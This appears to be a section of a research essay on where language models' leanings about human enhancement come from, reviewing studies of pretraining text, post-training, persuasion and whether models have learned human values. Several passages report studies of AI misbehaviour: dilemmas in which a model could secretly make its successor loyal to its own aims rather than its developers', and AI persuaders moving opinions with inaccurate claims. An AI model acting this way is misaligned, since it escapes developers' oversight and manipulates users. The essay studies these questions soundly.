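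### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation for a lean is the volume of text on each side. A model trained on much more criticism of brain chips than praise will probably continue a neutral passage about them critically. Scholarly text could also have more influence than its volume suggests, because developers often repeat text they consider high-quality or save it for the last part of pretraining. The answers of a model trained this way should be closer to the views of philosophers, most of whom consider human genetic engineering permissible, than to newspaper coverage.

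The other explanations concern post-training. People who write sample answers or rate replies may favour answers that match their own outlook, and so may the developers who instruct them. Developers may train the model to stay balanced on contested questions, which would lead it to give fewer verdicts of either kind. Or the model may learn caution about harm from thousands of examples about weapons and overdoses, and then apply it to a pill that improves memory.

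| Explanation | Base model | Change in post-training | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of text | Leans towards the majority view in its text | Little change of direction | The lean varies between technologies as the text does |
| Extra weight on scholarly text | Leans towards scholars' views | Little change of direction | The lean grows when selected text arrives late in pretraining |
| Outlook of raters and developers | No lean, or a different one | The lean appears | Models from different companies differ |
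| Rules requiring balance | Could lean either way | Fewer verdicts on both sides | The model is just as reticent about other disputes |
| Caution learned as harm avoidance | Could lean either way | More advice against enhancement | Equally risky medical treatments get the same advice |

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it separates the two explanations about pretraining text from the other three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model answers 100 questions about longer lives with 50 favourable verdicts, 20 unfavourable verdicts and 30 neutral replies. After post-training, it gives 15 favourable verdicts, 5 unfavourable verdicts and 80 neutral replies. The favourable share of verdicts is now 75%, compared with 71% before. In this case, pretraining produced the lean, and post-training only made the model express it less often. If post-training had instead left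 5 favourable verdicts and 15 unfavourable ones, the favourable share would have dropped to 25%. Learned caution or the raters' outlook could explain that drop, but a rule of balance could not.

### Interviewing a base model

An early comparison of this kind pointed to post-training. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. Developers have since replaced all of those models and changed how they train new ones.

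Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* from one pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version. Across 12 scales of political ideology, the post-trained version was on average 11% more liberal. Most of that difference comes from one scale about sexism, on which the two versions were 95% apart. Without that scale, the average difference is about 3%.

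The base model strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale and with the claim that the country needs a mighty leader to destroy "radical new ways". But on a scale that made it choose between two positions, it took the most liberal position every time. This looks more like a tendency to agree with statements than a conservative lean. A base model has had no training in answering questions, so its replies to a questionnaire can be misleading.

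Neuman and colleagues also asked seven assistants to estimate how much of their own political lean came from fine-tuning, and their estimates also averaged 11%. This agreement adds little evidence, because a model contains no record of which stage of training changed it.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. It compares base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, 14 in all. The base models already separated kinds of moral language in roughly the way human labellers do. Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, in a pattern that varied by family. So pretraining seems to supply a model's moral concepts, but a model can have those concepts without leaning toward either side.

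### Political text and political answers

The best evidence about the volume of text comes from models with published training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three such models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training ones took a political side, but more of these leaned left than right in every collection.

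| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Last part of pretraining | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 2.55 |
| Sample conversations (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected replies (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 4.46 |

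The researchers then measured the models' own positions. They took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as one proposing free childcare, and collected 2,160 answers to each from every model, using many wordings. They grouped the results into eight policy issues and calculated how closely each model's positions matched those in its training text. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the training text leaned least on law and order, and the models mostly had no strong position on that issue either.

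The base version of OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, but more weakly. Its positions correlated at 0.91 with the text from the last part of pretraining. After the model was trained on sample conversations, its positions correlated at 0.96 with those conversations. Ceron and colleagues infer that pretraining largely established the match between text and answers, and that post-training then strengthened most of the positions.

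This is weaker evidence than the high correlations suggest. Each is calculated from only eight points, and both the text and the models tended to support left-wing policies and oppose right-wing ones. A model that supported every left-wing policy to the same degree would also have correlated strongly with this text. The pretraining collections were so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Pythia, the oldest of the three models, gave so many unusable answers that its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues say that they found an association and did not show that changing the text would change the model.

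Their figures are weak evidence against the idea that selected, high-quality text creates the lean. OLMo 3's developers filtered Dolmino 3 more carefully than Dolma 3, but Dolmino 3 had a slightly lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text. This evidence is weak because quality filters don't select only for scholarship, and scholars could differ from the public more on enhancement than on taxes.

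### Which part of post-training matters?

Post-training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, then preference optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both steps. As they went, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to rate how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and its ratings matched the researchers' own in 92% of the cases they checked.

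Fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the sample answers. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca consists of artificial tasks, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. When the same model trained on Alpaca, it barely became more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 points. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no plan to teach them about immigration.

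An assistant could pick up an apparent lean on enhancement in the same way. If the sample answers are mostly agreeable, it may say yes both when asked whether people should live to 200 and when asked whether they should not. If the answers came from an older, more evasive chatbot, it may copy the habit of avoiding a verdict. Either could happen even if the writers of the samples had no opinion about enhancement.

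Preference optimisation usually did much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in two popular collections differed mainly in tone, length and style, and took nearly the same positions. "Minimal" is too strong a word for some of their results, though, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They also wrote replies to 9,453 prompts that did take opposite sides, to see what a clear difference would do. One method, DPO, could then move the models a long way, especially towards a position they already favoured. Another, PPO, still changed support for immigration by no more than 2 points. PPO in effect maximises

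score of the reply − β × distance from the fine-tuned model,

where a separate model supplies the score and β sets the penalty for moving away. With a large β, the model stays close to what fine-tuning taught it, and the researchers saw larger shifts when they reduced β.

These results weaken the explanation that the lean comes from raters. Raters can pass on their opinions about enhancement only when they choose between replies that disagree about it. If both replies set out the arguments for and against living to 200, a transhumanist and a follower of Kass might well prefer the same one. But the experiment used public data and small models, and companies may collect replies that differ more. Bhatia and colleagues also did not study pretraining, so they can't say how much of a model's position predates fine-tuning.

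### Changing the pretraining text on purpose

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the causal effect of pretraining text with an experiment. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly.

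The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it dilemmas with two options. In one, it had to design its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to its own aims instead of its developers'. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option in 45% of cases. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. On questions that came from textbooks and had no matching artificial documents, the documents about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, but those about badly behaved AI made no difference.

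So pretraining text can cause a model to favour one kind of choice, and the effect can survive later training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the amount of text was a poor guide to its effect. The two sets of artificial documents were almost equal in number, but one moved the base model by 36 points and the other by 6. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. Counting favourable and critical documents about enhancement would therefore not be enough to predict an assistant's answers.

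The result also may not carry over to enhancement. Those documents described how an AI assistant acts, and the test asked the model to act as one. An essay by Bostrom describes what a human philosopher thinks about ageing, and a model may learn to imitate him without giving his opinion when it speaks as an assistant. A document in which an AI assistant recommends longer lives might have a larger effect. Tice and colleagues could also afford to train only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones.

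### Differences between companies

If developers shape their models' values, models from different companies should disagree. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such disagreements without asking the models for their opinions. They gave 19 models a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. They did this for 3,991 people with some political importance, in up to six languages.

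The judgements varied with the language of the request and the company's home region. American models asked in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians more favourably than Chinese models asked in Chinese did. Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and environmental protection, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

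Gemini and Grok probably learned from much of the same public web, which suggests that their companies' choices matter. But those choices include both which text to keep and how to post-train, and this comparison can't separate their effects. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes. They also compared models by company and country without measuring the views of the people who built them, so their evidence doesn't fully support their title.

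Their method would work well for studying views on enhancement. A researcher could ask a model to describe Kass, Sandel, Bostrom and Savulescu, then have each description rated for how approving it is. Few users would notice that such a request tests the model's values, and a model trained to avoid opinions might still reveal one in its choice of adjectives.

### Why a left-liberal lean does not settle the matter

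Nearly all this research is about politics, and it mostly finds that models lean to the liberal left. That lean does not imply a transhumanist or bioconservative view, since both camps have left and right wings.

A political imbalance in training text affects the balance of views on enhancement only if left-wing and right-wing writers differ about enhancement. Suppose a collection contains 300 left-wing documents about embryo editing and 100 right-wing ones, and half of each group support it while the other half oppose it. There are then 200 documents on each side, and adding another thousand left-wing documents with the same split would keep the two sides equal. Nobody has measured whether left-wing and right-wing writers differ about enhancement in the text that models learn from.

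The moral priorities that models report don't settle the question either. Neuman and colleagues asked seven assistants to rank five moral concerns that psychologists use to compare liberals and conservatives. All seven ranked care first and fairness second, as liberals tend to. Care for the old is a reason to treat ageing, but fairness is a reason to worry about treatments that only the rich can buy. Purity, the concern closest to Kass's repugnance, came third for four assistants and last for the other three. Ranking purity low would remove one reason to oppose enhancement, but Habermas and Agar give other reasons that don't depend on purity.

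### The Bioalignment study

*Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) is closer to the subject because it concerns models' attitudes to biology and includes an attempt to change them. Northen and Wang tested whether models expect more from biological or synthetic solutions to engineering problems. They wrote 50 prompts about materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms, each describing a problem and six places to look for a solution, three biological and three synthetic. For a material stronger than carbon fibre, the choices included the club of a mantis shrimp and a library of synthetic polymers.

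The prompts asked for the quantities in the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet:

f* = p − (1 − p) ÷ b.

Here p is the probability of winning, b is the profit per unit staked, and f* is the fraction of one's money to bet. With p = 0.6 and b = 2, a gambler should bet 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of their money. The published score uses only p, the model's estimate of the chance that a source will lead to something better than the best existing technology. The score is the average p for the biological sources minus the average p for the synthetic ones, so +0.10 means the model rated the biological sources 10 percentage points more likely to succeed on average.

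| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.164 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.059 |
| Llama 8B | −0.031 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | −0.038 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.045 |
| GPT-4o | −0.053 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.111 |
| Llama 3B | −0.141 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.143 |

Seven of the ten models favoured synthetic solutions at least slightly, though several scores were close to zero. Two versions of Gemini scored near opposite ends of the range, so a company's general outlook can't be the whole explanation.

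Claude Opus 4.5's first place is hard to interpret because the model helped write the prompts. It may have described the biological options in terms that later swayed its own answers, a possibility Northen and Wang acknowledge. They also say they tested all the models between late December 2024 and early February 2025, but a note under one table gives January 2026 for GPT-5.2. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.5 was available in early 2025, so the earlier dates are probably a year too early.

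The researchers next took the two small open models with the lowest scores and fine-tuned them on papers about biological problem-solving. The full collection had 6,636 papers and about 22 million tokens, but they used only a quarter of it for their main results. Llama 3B's score rose from −0.141 to −0.009. They fine-tuned Qwen 3B on even less, 544 questions and answers, and its score rose from −0.111 to −0.057. Neither model lost much ability on standard tests.

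The format of the material mattered. Llama 3B scored −0.008 after training on the whole collection as plain text, and +0.102 after training only on questions and answers made from the papers. This result, like *Value Drifts*, suggests that sample answers change what an assistant favours more efficiently than plain text does.

The smaller differences are less reliable. Northen and Wang report scores of +0.082 and +0.028 for what appears to be the same training set-up, and that gap is as large as the entire change in Qwen 3B's score. Llama 3B's score also went up and down as training continued. A comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated papers would help show how much of the change came from the biology.

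The study shows how little training it can take to change a small model's judgements about technology. A developer who fine-tuned a model on medical papers for some other purpose could change its answers about human enhancement without meaning to. But the study doesn't measure views on enhancement itself. Someone who expects great things from mantis shrimps might revere nature and want to leave the human body alone, or might be eager to re-engineer it with genes from other species. A transhumanist who hopes to upload minds might prefer silicon to cells.

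### Written rules and learned caution

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude "to have good values" and to avoid unsafe or unethical actions. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions". A Lawfare article reports that the constitution also asks for "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions.

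OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One of its rules is "Assume an objective point of view", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The Spec also forbids steering users by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models had become better at following the document. This result was preliminary and came from the company's own tests, and OpenAI said that changes to the rules might explain part of it.

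If models follow these rules, they should often decline to give a verdict on enhancement, but the rules alone would not make the remaining verdicts favour one side. The rules also leave room for opinions when a user asks for one, for example by asking Claude directly whether immortality would be good. It is also unclear which questions count as political. Whether the law should allow edited embryos is plainly a political question, but whether a life of 300 years would become dull is a philosophical one. A model that followed Anthropic's rule closely might therefore give opinions less often on the embryo question than on the boredom question, and a researcher could check this by asking both.

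Other parts of the same documents could make Claude more permissive about enhancements that adults choose for themselves. Lawfare describes the constitution's values as Western and liberal, and notes that they include people's autonomy and right to self-determination.

Learned caution would make a model's answers look more bioconservative, though the evidence for this effect is indirect. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models favour inaction in moral dilemmas, and thought fine-tuning for use as a chatbot was the likely source. Matched questions about treatment and enhancement could distinguish caution from bioconservatism, because a merely cautious model would hesitate equally over both when the risks and benefits were the same.

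### How an open model could settle the question

OLMo 3 would suit a direct test, because its developers have released the text and a copy of the model from each main stage of training. Researchers could question the model after general pretraining, after training on selected text at the end of pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation.

To avoid interviewing a base model, they could give every version the same unfinished passages and compare the probabilities of two endings. After "A safe treatment that let everyone live to 200 would be a", for example, the endings might be "blessing" and "curse". The score for each passage would be

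log P(favourable ending) − log P(unfavourable ending),

which is zero when the two are equally likely. "Blessing" may be a commoner word than "curse" in any context, so the researchers would need many pairs of endings, and similar passages about subjects unrelated to enhancement for comparison. If the score was high from the start, the volume of text would be the likeliest cause. A jump after the selected text would suggest that its extra weight mattered, and a jump after fine-tuning would point to the sample answers.

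They could then try to create a lean, as Tice and colleagues did for the conduct of AI. In that study, adding documents only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, models given the good documents late chose badly in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for models given them from the beginning. The late version needed only a billion extra tokens, half of them from artificial documents. A full training run of 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the extra billion would take about 36 hours if training time rises in proportion to the number of tokens.

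That would make it affordable to train several copies of a model on essays in favour of radical enhancement, several on essays against it and several on essays about something else, and then give them all the same post-training. If the finished assistants still disagreed about living to 200, the essays would have caused the disagreement. If only the base models disagreed, post-training would have removed the essays' effect, and anyone looking for the source of an assistant's lean would do better to start with the sample answers used in post-training.

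## What does the split mean for the claim that models have learned human values?

Some researchers are hopeful about alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people would want, because language models already seem to understand human values well. People write about right and wrong constantly, and a program that predicts their writing can usually tell a kind act from a cruel one. When optimists apply this to new technology, they argue roughly as follows:

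1. A model handles a moral question well if the question resembles ones in its training text, and is more likely to go wrong if it resembles none of them.
2. Pretraining text covers almost everything people have written about, including inventions that nobody has made yet.
3. So a new technology will rarely confront a model with a moral question it has never met.
4. So a model that has learned human values from this text will apply them to new technology much as people would.

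The first step is reasonable if resemblance is a matter of degree. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that researchers too often ask only whether a question falls inside or outside the training text, when how far outside it falls also matters. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, relies on something like the second step in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He doubts that AI systems would end up with aims worthless by human standards, partly because their development starts with a vast amount of human writing.

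Enhancement ought to be an easy case for this argument. In 1923, Haldane was already predicting the engineering of human biology, and people argued about designer babies for decades before any company offered to rank embryos by intelligence. The third step therefore holds, but the fourth fails because people who apply their values to enhancement reach opposite conclusions.

### Wide coverage without agreement

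Pretraining does nothing to resolve the disagreement. Suppose that passages about living to 200 end with "curse" 60% of the time and "blessing" 40% of the time, and that nothing earlier in the passage hints at the author's view. If the model gives "curse" a probability of *p*, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when *p* is 0.6. For a model that was 99% sure of "curse", it would be about 1.85. So the best predictor reproduces the disagreement in its actual proportions, and more text of the same kind would only make its 60% estimate more exact.

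A model that advises someone also needs a rule for choosing a side, such as agreeing with the majority, with the user, or with whichever authors reason best. The training text contains arguments for each of these rules too.

The claim that models have learned human values can therefore mean that they can describe what people value or that they act on it. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He expects advanced systems to become capable of the kind of moral reasoning people would endorse on reflection, but thinks it will be harder to make sure they use it. He also accepts that people might endorse different reasoning even after reflection. Someone would then have to decide whose reasoning the system should follow, and a transhumanist and a follower of Kass would decide differently.

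Post-training can make the problem harder to see. Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that post-training makes models give longer answers that combine information from several of the base model's answers. A reply that sets out both Kass's case and Bostrom's helps someone who wants to understand the debate. But if a fertility clinic has a model write its standard letter to patients, the letter will either offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence or leave this out, and neither version is neutral.

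Even where the text does agree, later training may matter more. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding documents to the training of a model about the size of its o4-mini, between pretraining and post-training. The documents came from Tice and colleagues and described AI systems behaving well or badly. Both kinds made the model behave slightly better in chat tests, but neither made a detectable difference when it carried out tasks as an agent. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, had a larger effect than the documents in every test that differed from the training. Tice and colleagues had found that the documents' effects survived post-training, so the evidence is mixed, but training a model on text about a subject does not guarantee how it will act.

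### Concepts that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, has a more basic doubt about coverage. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses death as an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police robot using the old definition would arrest them for killing their transplant patients. Doctors now generally define death by the brain, and they would have to revise the definition again if they learned to rebuild brains.

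In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering. Features that once occurred together now occur separately, and the old word no longer fits. According to the introduction to a series of posts with the same title, training data is always insufficient, so an AI system must be able to extend its concepts safely beyond that data.

At present, an old person has lived many years, is usually frail and has few years left. Radical life extension would separate these traits. A hospital with one donor kidney and a policy of preferring the younger patient might then have to choose between a woman of 150, who takes an anti-ageing treatment and can expect another 600 years, and a man of 40, who has refused the treatment and can expect another 40. She should get the kidney if the policy exists to save as many years of life as possible, but he should get it if the policy exists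 to give everyone a fair share of life. Today both reasons usually favour the same patient, so a model could learn the policy from thousands of cases without learning which reason was behind it.

Coverage helps more here than Armstrong's warning suggests. Bioethicists argue about whether a fair share of life matters as well as the number of years saved, and philosophers invent strange cases to separate features that normally go together. A model that has read them will know that the kidney could go to either person. Armstrong's other observation is more troubling for the optimist. In episode 18 of *AXRP* (2022), a podcast about AI risk, he said that a concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several possible ones. Here there are at least two, and the model has probably read good arguments for both.

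There may be no fact about which way of extending human values is right. Carlsmith considers this likely for at least some ethical questions, such as whether medical researchers may experiment on pigs. He thinks people can still care deeply about extending their values in their own way, even if no method is objectively correct. That is a good reason to want AI systems to reason as people do, but people have at least two ways of extending the same values to enhancement.

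### What an optimist can reply

An optimist could argue that a doctor who has read both Kass and Bostrom must also make up her mind, and nobody would say she lacked human values for choosing a side. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the split proves that models have learned nothing. But her patients can get a second opinion from a doctor who disagrees with her, while millions of people may consult the same model. If doctors lean in different directions, many of their influences cancel out, whereas one model's lean would push all its users the same way.

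Carlsmith also argues that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He thinks such mistakes are catastrophic only when they put people permanently on the wrong path. People could later reverse many of the enhancement decisions a model might advise on. An adult who regrets taking a memory drug, for example, can usually stop, but a heritable change that had spread through a population would be much harder to undo.

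A better reply is that the two camps share most of their values. Kass and Bostrom both want children to be loved and patients to know the risks, and neither wants governments to sterilise people. A model that acted only on these shared values could still refuse to help a clinic hide the failure rate of its embryo tests. Carlsmith similarly argues that two people with slightly different ideas of honesty may both behave honestly in the cases that matter.

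But this kind of agreement ends as enhancement becomes radical. Transhumanists and bioconservatives can agree that a treatment for dementia is good, but a model can't work out from their shared values whether people should live for a thousand years. Carlsmith himself says that unusual cases, which call for subtle judgement, require a closer match between the system's values and ours, but when people are divided on a question, there is no single set of values to match.

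The optimist can also point out that much of the dispute is about facts, and that a model could help by reporting the evidence accurately. This reply applies to most of the decisions clinics and regulators face this decade, but not to objections that would remain even if enhancement were safe and affordable. People also have to make decisions before the evidence is available, and how much risk to accept in the meantime is a question about values.

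These replies support a modest version of the claim, that models can learn the values people share and often apply them sensibly. But their training text can't determine what they should do when those values lead people to opposite conclusions.

### Enhancement changes the people who judge it

Letting people try enhancement and asking them later whether they were glad may not settle the matter, because an enhancement that alters the mind may also alter what the person wants. This approach works fairly well for most technologies, where people's wants stay the same. If laser surgery damages someone's sight, the patient still wants to see clearly and will complain.

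Suppose a brain implant makes a man much more intelligent but indifferent to company. He used to love evenings with his friends, but now he thinks those evenings were a waste of time and says the implant is the best thing that ever happened to him. He may be right, but he would probably say the same if the implant had damaged him.

His approval proves little. Suppose 95% of people would approve of the implant afterwards if it had improved their lives, and 90% would approve if it had made their lives worse. If someone thought the two outcomes equally likely, his approval should raise their confidence that it had helped from 50% to only 51% (0.95 ÷ 1.85). If 95% of patients approved of the eye surgery after a good result and 20% after a bad one, a patient's approval would raise that confidence from 50% to 83%.

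The enhanced man's values come partly from his implant, and bioconservatives have a similar problem. People who have always expected to die at about 85 may have taught themselves not to want a longer life, since they had no alternative, so their contentment with an ordinary lifespan is weak evidence that it is long enough.

The difficulty also varies with the technology. A drug that kept a woman's body young would leave her mind much as it was, at least for the first few decades, so her opinion of it would count for a lot. An implant that could be switched off would allow a better test. If its owner turned it off, enjoyed his friends again and still wanted it back on, his approval would mean much more. Embryo editing allows no such comparison, because the child has no earlier values to return to.

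Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks AI could make this kind of problem general. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they trained on, and he sees no reason why human values wouldn't fail in the same way. Even an AI system that was trying to help could give people new powers so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might lead to more or less random answers. He also worries that an AI system could sincerely produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

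A machine-learning researcher replied to Dai that deliberate human reasoning has coped surprisingly well with a world very different from the one people evolved in. That is true, but people had centuries to get used to cities and printing, and those changes did little to alter their brains. Dai accepts that people might eventually reason their way to correct judgements with enough time and friendly discussion, but he suspects that only a minority would. Another reader objected that reflection is the danger and gut feelings are the safeguard, because grand theories have persuaded people to kill against their instincts. Kass makes a similar argument about repugnance.

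Carlsmith suggests that enhanced human minds might help with questions that demand very human judgement. This is sensible for a question like how to govern space colonies. But relying on enhanced minds to decide whether to enhance human minds would be circular, because a bioconservative could object that the enhanced judges had already lost whatever the rest of us were trying to protect.

Asking what people would have thought if nobody had influenced them may not help either. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* takes up Dai's problem and argues that the answer will become steadily harder to work out in a society where people and AI systems constantly affect each other. It adds that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. If a society came to welcome thousand-year lives after years of talking to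 chatbots, for example, Kass would see the change as corruption, while Bostrom would see it as improvement.

### How far can a model change someone's mind?

Two recent studies give some idea of how much influence models have. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

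The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI systems moved it by a further 4.6 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write short messages at human speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing them.

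In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people questioned again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be chance. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, and enhancement was not one of the topics.

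A model can also influence people without arguing about the subject at hand. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would have the best overall results. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

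In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half it would not, so both moral outlooks would reject it. The researchers' method estimates a person's concern for consequences (*U*) and for rules (*D*) separately:

*U* = (share of harmful acts rejected when the results are bad) − (share rejected when the results are good)

*D* = (share rejected when the results are good) ÷ (1 − *U*).

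Someone who rejects 90% of the acts with bad results and 50% of those with good results has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

Each chatbot shifted people towards its own outlook. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their concern for rules and 0.98 in their concern for consequences, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had absorbed the chatbots' principles. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered what they decided with the chatbot.

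The second experiment is more relevant to enhancement. After discussing the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies on a seven-point scale. Talking to the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's concern for rules, and the researchers estimate that this lowered support for ten of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points. The ten included abortion rights, assisted dying, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Few people would support or oppose them as a group, but all were described as new. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no comparable effect.

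These estimates cover only the chatbot's influence through concern for rules, so its total effect on support could have been larger or smaller. The explanation is still plausible, and it would apply to enhancement. A model could make its users warier of embryo editing by discussing trolley problems with them, even if it did not itself lean for or against embryo editing.

### A couple choosing an embryo

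Suppose a couple with ten IVF embryos asks an assistant whether to pay for a test that ranks the embryos by predicted intelligence. The couple is undecided, knows little about genetics and has to choose within a few weeks.

The fading of persuasion over several months would be little comfort to them. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to support a policy can later change their mind, but a couple who choose an embryo while the chatbot's influence is near its strongest will have a child nine months later. Knowledge would also matter, since the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the topic.

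An ordinary assistant would probably move the couple much less than a model told to persuade them, but even a slight lean could matter across many couples. As an invented example, suppose that couples' enthusiasm for the test, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 25, and that those above 50 buy it. About 42% would buy the test. If the assistant raised everyone's enthusiasm by 2 points, the share would rise to about 45%, or roughly 3,000 more couples in every 100,000. A 10-point rise would bring it to about 58%. A bioconservative lean would reduce the share instead.

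The assistant could have this effect without saying anything false. It could quote the 14 IQ points that Nucleus advertises or the gain of about 7 points over an average embryo, and the first figure makes the test sound twice as valuable. If the assistant began instead with how much parents love children they did not choose, the couple might never ask about the numbers.

Carlsmith worries about manipulation in cases like this. A sufficiently capable system might predict that one honest explanation would lead people to say yes and another would lead them to say no. Asking them which explanation they prefer might not help, because the way it asked could also affect their answer. He thinks philosophers have not worked out where acceptable influence ends and manipulation begins. Developers' rules against selective emphasis would forbid the assistant from hiding the smaller figure, but they would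 not determine which consideration it should put first.

For this couple, the assistant would do better to start with the 7-point figure, and it should add that the figure is based on the testing company's own data. Both camps could accept this, but they would disagree about what the assistant should say if the couple then asked whether wanting a cleverer child was a good reason to choose one.
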